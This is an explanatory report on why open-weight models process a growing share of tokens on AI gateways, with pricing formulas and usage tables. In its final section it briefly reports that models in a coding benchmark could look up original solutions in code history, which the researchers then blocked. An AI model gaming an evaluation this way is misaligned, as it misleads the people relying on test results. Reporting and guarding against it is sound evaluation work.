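# Why open-weight models process a growing share of AI tokens, and what usage shares show about capability

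## What open-weight models are and how token share is calculated

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters other people can download and run on their own computers. Examples from 2026 include Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GLM 5.2 from Z.ai, both Chinese companies, as well as Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, runs only on computers belonging to its developer or to companies the developer has licensed.

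Until recently, closed models processed most of the tokens on services that route requests to many models and publish usage data. That changed on several of these services in 2026. One is run by Vercel, a US company that hosts web applications. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed less than 10% of the service's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, while accounting for only 14% of estimated spending. By October, their share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

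The cause of the rise is disputed. Customers may have moved to open-weight models because the models are cheap, because they have become good enough, or because customers want control over software they depend on. The published figures may also exaggerate the shift. Usage share may reveal little about the capability gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, because a model can attract a lot of traffic without being as capable as its rivals. Neither the cause of the rise nor its implications for capability can be clearly established without knowing what the shares measure.

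### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, or parameters, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. After that, anyone with the file of weights, code to run it and enough hardware can generate output without the training data. This step is called inference.

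Anyone who has the weights can run the model on hardware they own or rent (self-hosting), so no outside company handles the text. They can also train it further on their own documents or tasks (fine-tuning). Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but customers don't receive the resulting weights.

The most important permission for usage figures is the right to sell a model's output. Inference hosts such as Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten load open-weight models onto their own hardware and charge for what the models produce. Several hosts can offer the same model, competing with each other and with the developer that paid to train it. Some licences attach conditions, but Z.ai released GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, changes and resale, as Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) notes.

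Two customers who ask for the same open-weight model may get slightly different quality depending on the host. Hosts can store the weights at lower numerical precision, for example in 4 or 8 bits per number instead of 16, to save memory and money. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, a guide from another large routing service, warns that models compressed this way may do worse on some prompts.

### Why open weights are not open source

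Open-source software comes with its source code, so programmers can inspect, change and rebuild it. Weights alone do not allow this. A contributor to the *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, compared weights to a compiled program. If every compiled copy of the PostgreSQL database disappeared, the contributor could rebuild it from source at once, but nobody outside Meta could rebuild lost weights for Llama, its open-weight model, without the data and training code.

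The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI. A release must include the weights, code under an approved licence, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to "recreate a substantially equivalent system", as quoted in Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, but it need not include the data itself. OSI argues in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that requiring the data would confine open-source AI to the tiny niche of systems that can be trained on open data alone. Medical records are the standard example of data that a developer may legally train on but not share.

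Critics think this concedes too much. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) accepts that OSI has a point about private data, but suggests calling systems trained on such data "open weights" and keeping "open source" for systems that meet a stricter standard.

Most well-known releases fail even OSI's lenient test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires. Mozilla does mention a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which published the weights, data and training code of a national model. Whether a release meets the definition has little effect on usage counts, because a host needs only the weights and a suitable licence to start selling access to a model.

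### The path of a request

Suppose a company builds a customer-service assistant on GLM 5.2. When a customer types a question, the company's application sends it to a gateway, along with standing instructions and the name of the model. A gateway is a service that passes requests from applications to many models and records the traffic. It finds a host that offers the named model and sends the request there. OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway publish the most-cited figures.

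OpenRouter chooses a host partly at random. Its router compares hosts on their actual price, speed, how often they fail, and whether their output is in the right format. Most traffic goes to hosts close to the best, and the router picks among them at random, favoring the better ones. Hosts far behind still get a small share so that the router can detect any improvement. The chosen host runs the model and returns the answer through OpenRouter, along with the number of tokens it processed.

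The host and the gateway both handle the full text of the question and the answer, but the gateway need not keep it. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company by default logs only the time, the model and the token counts, and it offers a 1% discount to customers who let it store their text. Z.ai, which trained the model, receives nothing unless it is also the host. The developer of a closed model either hosts it or licenses another company to do so, as when Microsoft's Azure serves OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

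Customers can pay for requests sent through a gateway in two ways. They can buy credits from the gateway, which deducts the host's price for each request. OpenRouter adds no markup but charges a fee when customers buy credits; Vercel's *AI Gateway Pricing* lists neither a markup nor a platform fee. Customers can also open an account with the host and give the gateway their access key. The host then bills them directly, while the gateway still carries the request and counts its tokens. A gateway therefore has good records of token volume but much poorer records of what its customers pay, which affects every spending figure below.

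*Model release exhaustion* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's rankings exclude first-party traffic, because it doesn't pass through the gateway. First-party traffic is use of a model directly through its developer's own apps, subscriptions or programming interface, such as when someone uses ChatGPT or a company connects its software straight to Anthropic. The rankings also exclude self-hosting. The large cloud companies sell access to open-weight models too, but Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who tracks open-model adoption, has not seen those companies break down usage by type of model. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), he calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

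### Input, output and cached tokens

All these counts are in tokens, which are short stretches of text. A common word is often one token, a longer or rarer word may be several, and a comma can be one too. Models read and write in tokens, and sellers usually charge by them. Developers split text in different ways, so the same paragraph can be more tokens on one model than on another, and gateways rely on the host's count.

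Sellers charge different prices for input, output and cached tokens. Input tokens are sent by the application, and output tokens are generated by the model. Output costs more because the model must produce it one token at a time, whereas it can process input in bulk. Cached tokens are input that the host has processed recently and whose intermediate results it has kept, so it can skip most of the work. Nous Research, which resells access to models, lists Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra system at $5 per million input tokens, $30 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens, which is a typical spread.

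The financial-data company PitchBook uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens to represent a typical agentic task, in which a model works through many steps and uses tools (*Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, 2026). At Fugu Ultra's rates, without caching, the input would cost $0.30 and the output $0.36, so input would account for less than half of the cost despite making up five sixths of the tokens.

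Agentic work uses so many tokens because a model keeps no memory between calls, so it has to process the whole history again at each step. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and program code, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of model output and tool results, the input over ten calls comes to 10,000 + 11,000 + … + 19,000 = 145,000 tokens. Of these, 126,000 are repeats, and the text at the end is only 20,000 tokens long. At Fugu Ultra's rates, the input would cost about $0.73 without caching and about $0.16 if every repeat came from the cache, but caching would not change the token count.

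This is also why OpenRouter keeps the follow-up requests in a conversation with the same host while that host's cache is still fresh.

In April 2026, 22.2% of requests on Vercel's gateway ended with a tool call, in which the model calls a program to do something such as search a database or run code. Those requests carried 58.9% of all tokens, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026). Six months earlier, they made up 11.4% of requests and carried 31.6% of tokens. In April, the average request with a tool call used about five times as many tokens as the average request without one, since the other 77.8% of requests carried 41.1% of the tokens. Vercel says tool-using requests used about 2.6 times as many tokens as the rest, but that figure compares them with the average of all requests.

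A model built for agents can gain tokens much faster than it gains requests. From the start, Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5 (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026).

### Token share, spend share and relative price

Two fractions summarise the position of open-weight models in a dataset:

T (token share) = tokens that open-weight models processed / all tokens counted

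S (spend share) = money spent on open-weight models / all money spent

Together they give the average price of an open-weight token relative to a closed one. Let N be the number of tokens in the dataset and M the total spending. Open-weight models processed TN tokens for SM dollars, an average price of SM/TN. Closed models processed the remaining (1 − T)N tokens for (1 − S)M dollars. Dividing the open-weight price by the closed price removes M and N:

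r = [S / (1 − S)] / [T / (1 − T)]

For August 2026, Vercel's figures are T = 56% and S = 14%. The numerator is 0.14/0.86, or 0.163, and the denominator is 0.56/0.44, or 1.273, so r is about 0.13. An open-weight token therefore cost about an eighth as much as a closed one. Vaughan-Nichols gives the inverse, with closed tokens at about 7.8 times the price. Vercel's percentages are whole numbers, so rounding alone could put r anywhere between 0.12 and 0.136.

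The simpler ratio S/T, which is 0.25 for August, is easily confused with r. S/T compares open-weight tokens with the average of all tokens, more than half of which were open-weight by August.

With r fixed at its August value, the formula implies that a 70% token share would correspond to about 23% of spending, and that open-weight models would need about 89% of all tokens to reach half of spending. The gap between the two shares follows from the large difference in prices.

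Both inputs depend on counting rules. Vercel's volume covers all tokens passing through its gateway, so a cached token counts as much as a new one. Its spending figure values each request at the developer's published list price, because many teams use their own API keys and Vercel does not have their invoices. Databricks, a data-software company that publishes a similar index, prices cached tokens at the lower cached rate and states that the result is "not what Databricks bills". Some customers negotiate discounts, and if those go mostly to large buyers of closed models, list prices overstate what a closed token costs and the true r is higher than 0.13.

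The classification of models probably pushes r the other way. In its index for July, Vercel counted only four companies as open-weight, all of which serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It excluded Gemma, GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen, and calls this method conservative. If Vercel used the same rule for August, T is too low, and some cheap open-weight tokens are counted as closed, which lowers the average price of closed tokens. Databricks counts Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen as open-weight, so the two companies' shares are not directly comparable.

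Even with perfect data, r would compare average prices, not the prices of individual models. In July, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 sold for more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, while GPT-5-Nano, a closed model, cost a sixth of the gateway's average. A customer who switches from one model to another may therefore save far more than r would imply, or nothing. The ratio can also change from month to month while list prices stay the same, because customers send more of their work to the expensive open-weight models or to the cheap closed ones.

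## What the usage records show, 2024 to 2026

Open-weight models grew from about a third of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025 to a majority by June 2026. They passed half of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August. Databricks also tracks the open-weight share among its business customers. Each company has its own sample and its own rule for classifying models as open-weight, so their figures do not form one continuous series.

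### OpenRouter before 2026

The fullest record of the early period is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by a team at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The team analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They worked from log entries giving the time, model, host and number of tokens, without access to the text of any request, and added up input and output tokens for each week.

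The team counted a model as open if its weights were publicly available, and as closed if customers could use it only through a restricted interface. They classified each model separately, even when the same company made several, so OpenAI's GPT-OSS counts as open and OpenAI's other language models count as closed.

By late 2025, open models had reached about one third of tokens, but their average over the whole period was lower, at 26.7% of weekly tokens. Chinese open models averaged 13.0% and open models from elsewhere 13.7%. Closed models from outside China averaged 70%, so the remaining 3% or so must have gone to closed Chinese models. The open share was 40% within about four months after Aubakirova and colleagues described an equilibrium at "roughly 30%".

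Creative roleplay and coding assistance stood out among the uses, but the evidence on uses is thinner than the evidence on token shares. OpenRouter sorted about 0.25% of prompts by topic, using a Google text classifier on at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The sample included only customers who had agreed to share their data, and the labels are consistent only from May 2025. The roleplay category is also broad, covering adult content and some creative dialogue as well as role-playing games.

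### OpenRouter in 2026

OpenRouter publishes token counts every day. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) adds them up for the ten largest developers. In March 2026, closed developers had 60% of those tokens and open-weight developers 40%. By mid-June the split had reversed, on traffic of about 6 trillion tokens a day. Usage of closed models also grew over those three months, but much more slowly.

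Open-weight models held most of the top ten places in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with data through 6 September 2026. A preview of Tencent's Hy4 ranked first with 14.7 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked second with 12.9 trillion. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash and the newer of two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash followed with 12.4 trillion each. The other six were the older V4 Flash, MiniMax M3, Tencent's Hy3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, GLM 5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, with between 2.35 and 5.19 trillion tokens each.

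The rankings do not label models as open or closed. Eight of the top ten are open-weight, and GPT-5.6 Luna is closed. Hy4 is harder to classify, because developers sometimes sell access to a preview before they release the weights. Mozilla's chart of leading models lists such cases in a separate category, "weights promised, not shipped". The eight open-weight models account for 63% of the top ten's tokens, or 83% if Hy4 is included.

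These totals leave out requests that a user or an app keeps private, and OpenRouter ranks free and paid versions of a model separately. The MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra entries are free versions, and together they processed 8.7 trillion tokens, or 11% of the top ten's total. Those tokens raise the open-weight token share but add nothing to spending.

### Vercel month by month

Vercel published its first index in spring 2026, using seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. The index listed each developer's share but gave no total for open-weight models. Later editions included that total, with figures going back to April.

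| Service and basis of the count | Period | Open-weight token share | Open-weight spend share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, all models | Nov 2024 – Nov 2025, weekly average | 26.7% | – |
| OpenRouter, all models | Late 2025 | about 33% | – |
| OpenRouter, ten largest developers | March 2026 | 40% | – |
| OpenRouter, ten largest developers | Mid-June 2026 | 60% | – |
| OpenRouter, ten most-used models | To 6 September 2026 | 63%, or 83% with Hy4 | – |
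| Vercel | December 2025 | under 10% | – |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% (later given as 13%) | under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel | October 2026 edition | over 70% | – |

Each Vercel edition normally covers the previous month, so the figure of over 70% that heise online reported from the October edition is probably for September.

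The daily figures are consistent with the monthly ones. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), open-weight models processed 28.4% of Vercel's tokens on 24 June and 62% on 22 August, a record at the time, so the steepest part of the rise took about two months.

Open-weight models' share of tokens nearly tripled between April and June, but their share of spending stayed under 4%. In July their share of spending more than doubled, although their share of tokens rose by only seven percentage points. According to the relative price formula in the previous section, an open-weight token cost about a tenth as much as a closed one in June, a sixth in July and an eighth in August.

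Closed models' share of tokens on Vercel fell in July, but their use grew. Vercel's total volume rose by 59% that month. Given the change in shares, this means that closed tokens grew by about 43% and open-weight tokens nearly doubled. Customers as a whole used more of both, though some may have replaced closed models with open-weight ones.

### Databricks, and counts of customers

Databricks bases its index on requests that thousands of businesses send through its Unity Gateway. Its chart of the open-weight share covers only requests to models that Databricks hosts itself, while its charts of individual developers' shares also include requests that the gateway passes to outside providers. If customers use outside providers mainly for closed models, the open-weight share in the chart is higher than the share across the whole gateway.

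The share also depends on whether one counts tokens or customers. In June 2026, when open-weight models processed 29% of Vercel's tokens, roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers ran such a model in production. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, tracks which customers pay model-serving platforms, which sell access to open-weight and Chinese-developed models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for such a platform in July, up from 4.5% in January.

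These counts can rise slowly while token shares rise quickly, because a customer that processes billions of tokens counts the same as one that runs a small test. Ramp's figure is also incomplete because a payment to a platform does not identify which models the business used there, and a business that downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware makes no such payment.

### How each source draws the line

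Several companies release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI has GPT-OSS alongside its main GPT models, Google has Gemma alongside Gemini, and Alibaba withholds the weights of some Qwen models. Classifying usage by company therefore puts some of these models in the wrong category, which classifying each model separately can avoid.

Aubakirova and colleagues classify each model as open or closed, as does Databricks. The compilation of OpenRouter's daily counts classifies by developer instead, so OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models count toward the closed total, and a closed model counts toward the open total if its developer is classified as open.

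Vercel's July and August editions also sort by company, counting only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel contrasts this with its figure for enterprise customers, which includes open-weight models "regardless of which provider served them". Read literally, the rule for token shares also leaves out tokens from Moonshot's Kimi models when an independent inference host runs them.

The totals that Aubakirova and colleagues published indicate how many open-weight tokens such a rule can miss. Open-weight models from the ten developers with the most such traffic on OpenRouter processed 33.8 trillion tokens between November 2024 and November 2025. Vercel's four companies account for 17.7 trillion, or 52%. Most of the rest went through models from Alibaba (Qwen), Meta (Llama) and the French company Mistral. GPT-OSS and Gemma account for 7%, so moving only those two to the closed side would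 have a much smaller effect.

The mix has changed since then. In OpenRouter's September 2026 rankings, models from the same four companies processed 79% of the tokens that went to the eight open-weight models in the top ten, or 61% if Hy4 counts as open-weight. The four-company rule would still miss 21% to 39% of that traffic. Vercel's customers may favour different models from OpenRouter's, so neither percentage can be used to correct Vercel's figures, but both suggest that Vercel's published share for July, 36%, is too low.

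The two values for April may also differ because Vercel changed its rules or revised its data. Vercel put April's open-weight share at 11% in its July and August editions. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports the September edition's figure of 13% without mentioning the earlier one. Vercel warned in its July edition that past months could change "as data completes", and in its August edition that they could change as the methodology is updated.

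April's figure more likely rose because the data were revised than because Vercel began to count by model, which would bring in Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS. Vaughan-Nichols, who also reported on the September edition, gives 36% for July, the same as the four-company count a month earlier. A broader rule should have raised July's figure too, unless the added models had almost no traffic that month. The two-point difference in April matters little to a rise from 11% to 56%, but a change of rule would have mattered more, because it could have caused part of the jump in August.

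### Which developers gained

DeepSeek accounts for nearly all of the rise in open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway between April and July. It had less than 1% of tokens in April, 22.6% in June and about a quarter in July. From April to June, the open-weight total rose by 18 points while DeepSeek gained almost 22, so the combined share of MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai must have fallen from about 10% to about 6%. It rose to about 11% in July.

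Most of DeepSeek's traffic went to V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. It processed nearly a fifth of Vercel's tokens in July, 70% more than the next model and more than all of Google's models combined.

Google lost the most share on Vercel, falling from 38% of tokens in April to 24% in June and 10.7% in July. Its token count there also fell by nearly 30% in July, even though Vercel's total was growing fast. The change was concentrated in personal assistants, where Google's share dropped by more than half in a month while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Vercel found that most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek. Anthropic's share was higher in July (29.8%) than in April (26%), and OpenAI's was almost unchanged at about 13%.

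DeepSeek's share of spending barely moved in July. Moonshot and Z.ai supplied more than 90% of the growth in open-weight spending, through two models designed for long agentic tasks. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 became available on 16 June, and its daily tokens grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and by the last full day of July it ranked eighth on the gateway by tokens. Traffic to older Kimi models had fallen only slightly, so most of K3's traffic was new to Moonshot.

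Anthropic received 61% of Vercel's estimated spending in June, 65% in July and 64% in August, according to Vercel and Kitson. Over those three months, the open-weight share of spending rose by about ten points, and the share going to all other developers, including Google and OpenAI, fell from about 35% to 22%.

OpenRouter's record goes back further and shows more changes of leader. Early in the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, processed more than half of its open-weight tokens. By late 2025, no open-weight model had more than a quarter. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz describes MiniMax and Kimi models overtaking DeepSeek in late 2025 and early 2026, before releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the order again. The open-weight total kept rising as the leading models changed every few months.

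### How much of the traffic is Chinese-built

Aubakirova and colleagues classify each model by where its developer is based, and group Taiwan and Hong Kong with mainland China. Chinese open models processed as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13.0% over the year, just under half the average for all open models.

The Chinese share is higher when measured by total volume. Chinese developers account for 23.3 trillion, or 69%, of the 33.8 trillion tokens that the ten leading developers of open-weight models processed. An average of weekly shares counts every week equally, but Chinese models grew most in the second half of 2025, when OpenRouter was carrying more traffic. The list of ten also omits smaller developers, which may be less often Chinese.

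TNG, a German consultancy that ranks eighth on the list with 1.13 trillion tokens, is a borderline case even in this count. Its best-known models combine weights released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They are German if models are classified by the developer's location, although DeepSeek did nearly all of the training.

By September 2026, Chinese developers had moved much further ahead on OpenRouter. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was the only open-weight model from outside China in the top ten. Chinese models processed 92% of the top ten's open-weight tokens, or 94% if Hy4 counts as open-weight. Their share of all open-weight tokens on OpenRouter could be lower, because American and European models may be more common below the top ten.

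Vercel's token shares can't be used to compare Chinese open-weight models with others, because its open-weight total counts only four companies, all of them Chinese. If a user switched from Kimi to Gemma, the total would fall even though both models are open-weight. The figures do show that Chinese developers of open-weight models accounted for at least 36% of all the gateway's tokens in July.

Databricks counts American models such as Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma as open-weight, but in the 2 November edition it groups them with Alibaba's Qwen under "Other". The only open-weight developers with their own entries are Z.ai (listed as Zhipu), DeepSeek and Moonshot.

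## The view that low prices explain the rise

On this view, customers send each kind of work to the cheapest model that can do it adequately, and in 2026 most of those models were open-weight. High-volume work where mistakes do little harm moves to open-weight models first, while work where mistakes are serious stays with the best closed models. As a result, the use of open-weight models, measured in tokens, grows much faster than spending on them, as happened on Vercel's gateway.

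The view also assumes that switching models is easy, which is true on the gateway. Vercel describes changing models as a one-line edit, and Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, put the half-life of a model there at six weeks.

### Why open-weight tokens are cheap

Competition between inference hosts pushes prices down. On 8 October 2026, the price tracker ModelIndex.ai listed 31 providers of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). DeepSeek charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours. Eight other companies charged less for both. For example, DeepInfra charged $0.14 and $0.42, and Decart, which runs the model at 4-bit precision, charged $0.09 and $0.18. Fireworks and Baseten charged $0.30 and $1.20, the same as DeepSeek's peak rate, so some customers evidently pay extra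 for speed, reliability or a familiar supplier.

None of these hosts paid to train the model. A host has to cover its chips, electricity and staff, and if it charges much more than that, customers can buy the same model elsewhere. DeepSeek paid for the training, but competition from the other hosts limits how much of that cost it can recover through its prices. In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed V4 Flash at $0.22 for input and $0.66 for output off-peak. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page lists the same version at $0.09 and $0.18, or about half that for jobs that can wait 24 hours. A closed model also competes with other models, but no other company can sell it without the developer's permission.

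The cheapest open-weight models also need little computation for their size. They use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into blocks and runs only a few of them for each token. According to Doubleword, V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, or under 5%. Each parameter in use takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 26 billion operations. A chip that rented for $3 an hour and sustained 400 trillion operations a second would process a million input tokens in 65 seconds, for about 5 cents. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the same job would take almost 24 minutes and cost about $1.18.

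V4.1 Flash, which replaced V4 Flash on 10 September, takes this further. It has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when it reads input and 16 billion when it writes output (DeepSeek, 2026). Agents read far more than they write, so most of their tokens are processed with the smaller number of active parameters. The model's cache also needs only a quarter as much fast memory as before.

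All the parameters have to fit in memory, even though most are unused for any one token. A host therefore needs a lot of hardware before it can serve its first customer, and many customers to keep that hardware busy. This favours large hosts over companies that run a model for themselves, and it means low token prices depend on high volume.

Only one of these causes, competition between hosts, requires open weights. A closed developer can also use a mixture of experts and charge little more than its running costs.

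### What developers charge

Franzen compiled list prices from the developers' own pages on 10 September (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, 2026). The table below shows a selection of them and adds Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September at 20% below the price of Opus 5 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026). The last column shows what PitchBook's typical agentic task, with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, would cost at each price without caching.

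| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, Contributor tier (Meta) | Closed | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.008 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Open | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.016 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Closed | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.026 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.032 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google), price to end of 2026 | Closed | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.090 |
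| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $0.137 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.48 |

Prices vary more within each group than between them. For this task, Kimi K3 costs about 22 times as much as V4.1 Flash but only a quarter less than Opus 5.5. Customers who choose K3 over Opus 5.5 may be saving money, but price explains their choice much less well than it explains the choice of DeepSeek.

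Caching widens some of these price gaps and closes others. Franzen considers an agent that rereads 500,000 tokens of stored context on each of 100 requests. At the published rates for cached input, the rereading would cost $0.15 on V4.1 Flash off-peak, $15 on Kimi K3, $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 on Opus 5. At Opus 5.5's lower cached rate of $0.20 per million tokens, it would cost $10, which makes Anthropic's closed model cheaper than Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 for cached input.

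### The buyer's choice

A low price is not enough if the model fails too often. Let c be what a model costs per task, p its probability of success, and L the loss from a failure, such as the cost of redoing the work or refunding a customer. The expected cost of the task is

E = c + (1 − p)L

Suppose a closed model costs $1.00 per task and succeeds 95% of the time, while an open-weight one costs $0.10 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a failure costs $2, the closed model's expected cost is $1.10 and the open-weight model's is $0.30. If a failure costs $100, the figures are $6.00 and $10.10. Setting the two expected costs equal gives the loss at which the buyer has no reason to prefer either:

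L* = (difference in cost) / (difference in success rate) = $0.90 / 0.05 = $18

A buyer should use the open-weight model for work where a failure costs less than $18, and the closed model for the rest. A model is adequate here when its extra failures cost less than the buyer saves by choosing it.

When a failure is easy to spot and the task is cheap to repeat, the buyer can try again until it succeeds. The useful measure is then the one OpenAI recommends, the full cost of the work divided by the number of successful tasks. Without any cost for checking, that comes to $1.05 for the closed model and $0.11 for the open-weight one. But if a person has to review every attempt, the closed model becomes cheaper once a review costs more than $16.10, because the open-weight model needs more attempts.

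Volume also affects whether a switch is worthwhile, although it does not appear in the formula for L*. With a $2 loss from failure, the open-weight model saves $0.80 per task. If testing it and adapting the software costs $8,000, the switch pays for itself after 10,000 tasks. Large applications are therefore likely to spread their work over more models than small ones do. Vercel's report on May traffic, which Host Hunters republished, fits this prediction. Most applications with the lowest volumes used a single model, while most applications with over a million requests used at least 11.

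Many buyers can't do this calculation precisely. Franzen cites a July survey of 170 enterprises in which only 47% said they rigorously tracked what they spent on AI computing and what they got for it. Low prices could still explain the rise, since a price difference of ten times or more is obvious without careful accounting, but the price view is poor at predicting how buyers respond to small differences.

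The formula also shows why we cannot determine what caused the rise from token shares alone. If the open-weight model in the example improves from 90% to 93%, L* goes from $18 to $45, and more work moves to it even though no price has changed. Cutting the open-weight model's price would raise L* much less, because that price is already close to zero. Even making the model free would raise L* only to $20.

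### Who moved, and what they moved

DeepSeek's rise to about a quarter of the tokens on Vercel's gateway between April and July is the best evidence for the price view. Most of the gain came from Google's share, and the shift was clearest in personal assistants, as the view predicts. These assistants handle many cheap requests, and a user who gets a poor answer can often ask again. In June Google processed 57% of the tokens in personal assistants and 54% in education, but less than 2% in coding agents, according to Vercel.

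This change may be smaller or less widespread than it looks. Vercel attributes part of Google's fall between April and June to the end of an unusual surge in April, so starting the comparison there exaggerates the loss. Google's token count fell in July along with its share, so some traffic must have left, but shares don't track individual customers, and a few very large applications could account for much of that traffic.

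The same division appears within coding. In July DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens on the gateway, while Anthropic collected more than 80% of the spending. So customers were not choosing by price alone, nor did they always want the best model. Coding includes both trivial changes and difficult design problems, and customers can send them to different models.

Spending per token also differs between kinds of customer. In June, applications sold to businesses accounted for 46% of the gateway's tokens and 60% of spending. Consumer applications accounted for 43% of tokens and 26% of spending, so their average token cost less than half as much as one from a business application. Agents that do back-office work accounted for 5% of tokens and 14% of spending. Vercel plausibly takes a high cost per token as a sign that wrong answers are expensive, but it does not measure losses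 from failure, and back-office work may instead be harder or require more output.

The average price customers paid per token on Vercel's gateway also fell, by 13.6% from June to July and, Kitson reports, by a further 23.2% in August. Vercel calculated that July's average would have been about the same as June's if customers had kept the same mix of models, so July's fall came from their move to cheaper models rather than from price cuts. Three in five of the larger teams changed at least a quarter of their mix that month.

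Those changes went in both directions. About a quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, typically from an above-average level. Another quarter paid at least 20% more, typically after paying less than average. Some of this is probably chance, because an unusually expensive month tends to be followed by a cheaper one. Still, many teams evidently moved some work to better models while others economised.

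Evidence from outside Vercel points the same way. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, the spending platform, showing that the effective price American businesses pay for a million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 by September. The most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60% since March. OpenRouter takes a roughly fixed percentage of what customers spend, so the average price of a token there must have fallen by a similar amount. Asplund attributes this to developers replacing expensive models with cheaper open-weight ones on easier tasks.

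These customers accepted lower quality. *Model release exhaustion* weights models by their OpenRouter traffic in the week of 10 August and finds that the average token came from a model scoring about 23% below the best available model on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined benchmark score. The average price was about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

Companies that want to spend less on AI don't always switch to open-weight models. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, interviewed more than 50 companies in June and found that budgets for AI use had become normal, with monthly caps per employee of $250 at one company and around $2,000 at others. They thought reports of companies slashing their AI spending were overblown. Some firms that did cut spending stayed with the same closed developer. A travel company with 800 engineers changed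 its default from Claude Opus to the cheaper Claude Sonnet, and an aerospace manufacturer turned off Opus 4.8 altogether.

### Price per task

Savings per token can disappear if a cheap model uses more tokens to finish a task. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, tested this in July 2026 on changes that Databricks' engineers had already made to the company's code. For each change, they gave the model a description of the goal, removed the tests that came with the original solution, and ran those tests once the model declared the task complete. They also blocked access to the code's history after finding that models could look up the original solution there.

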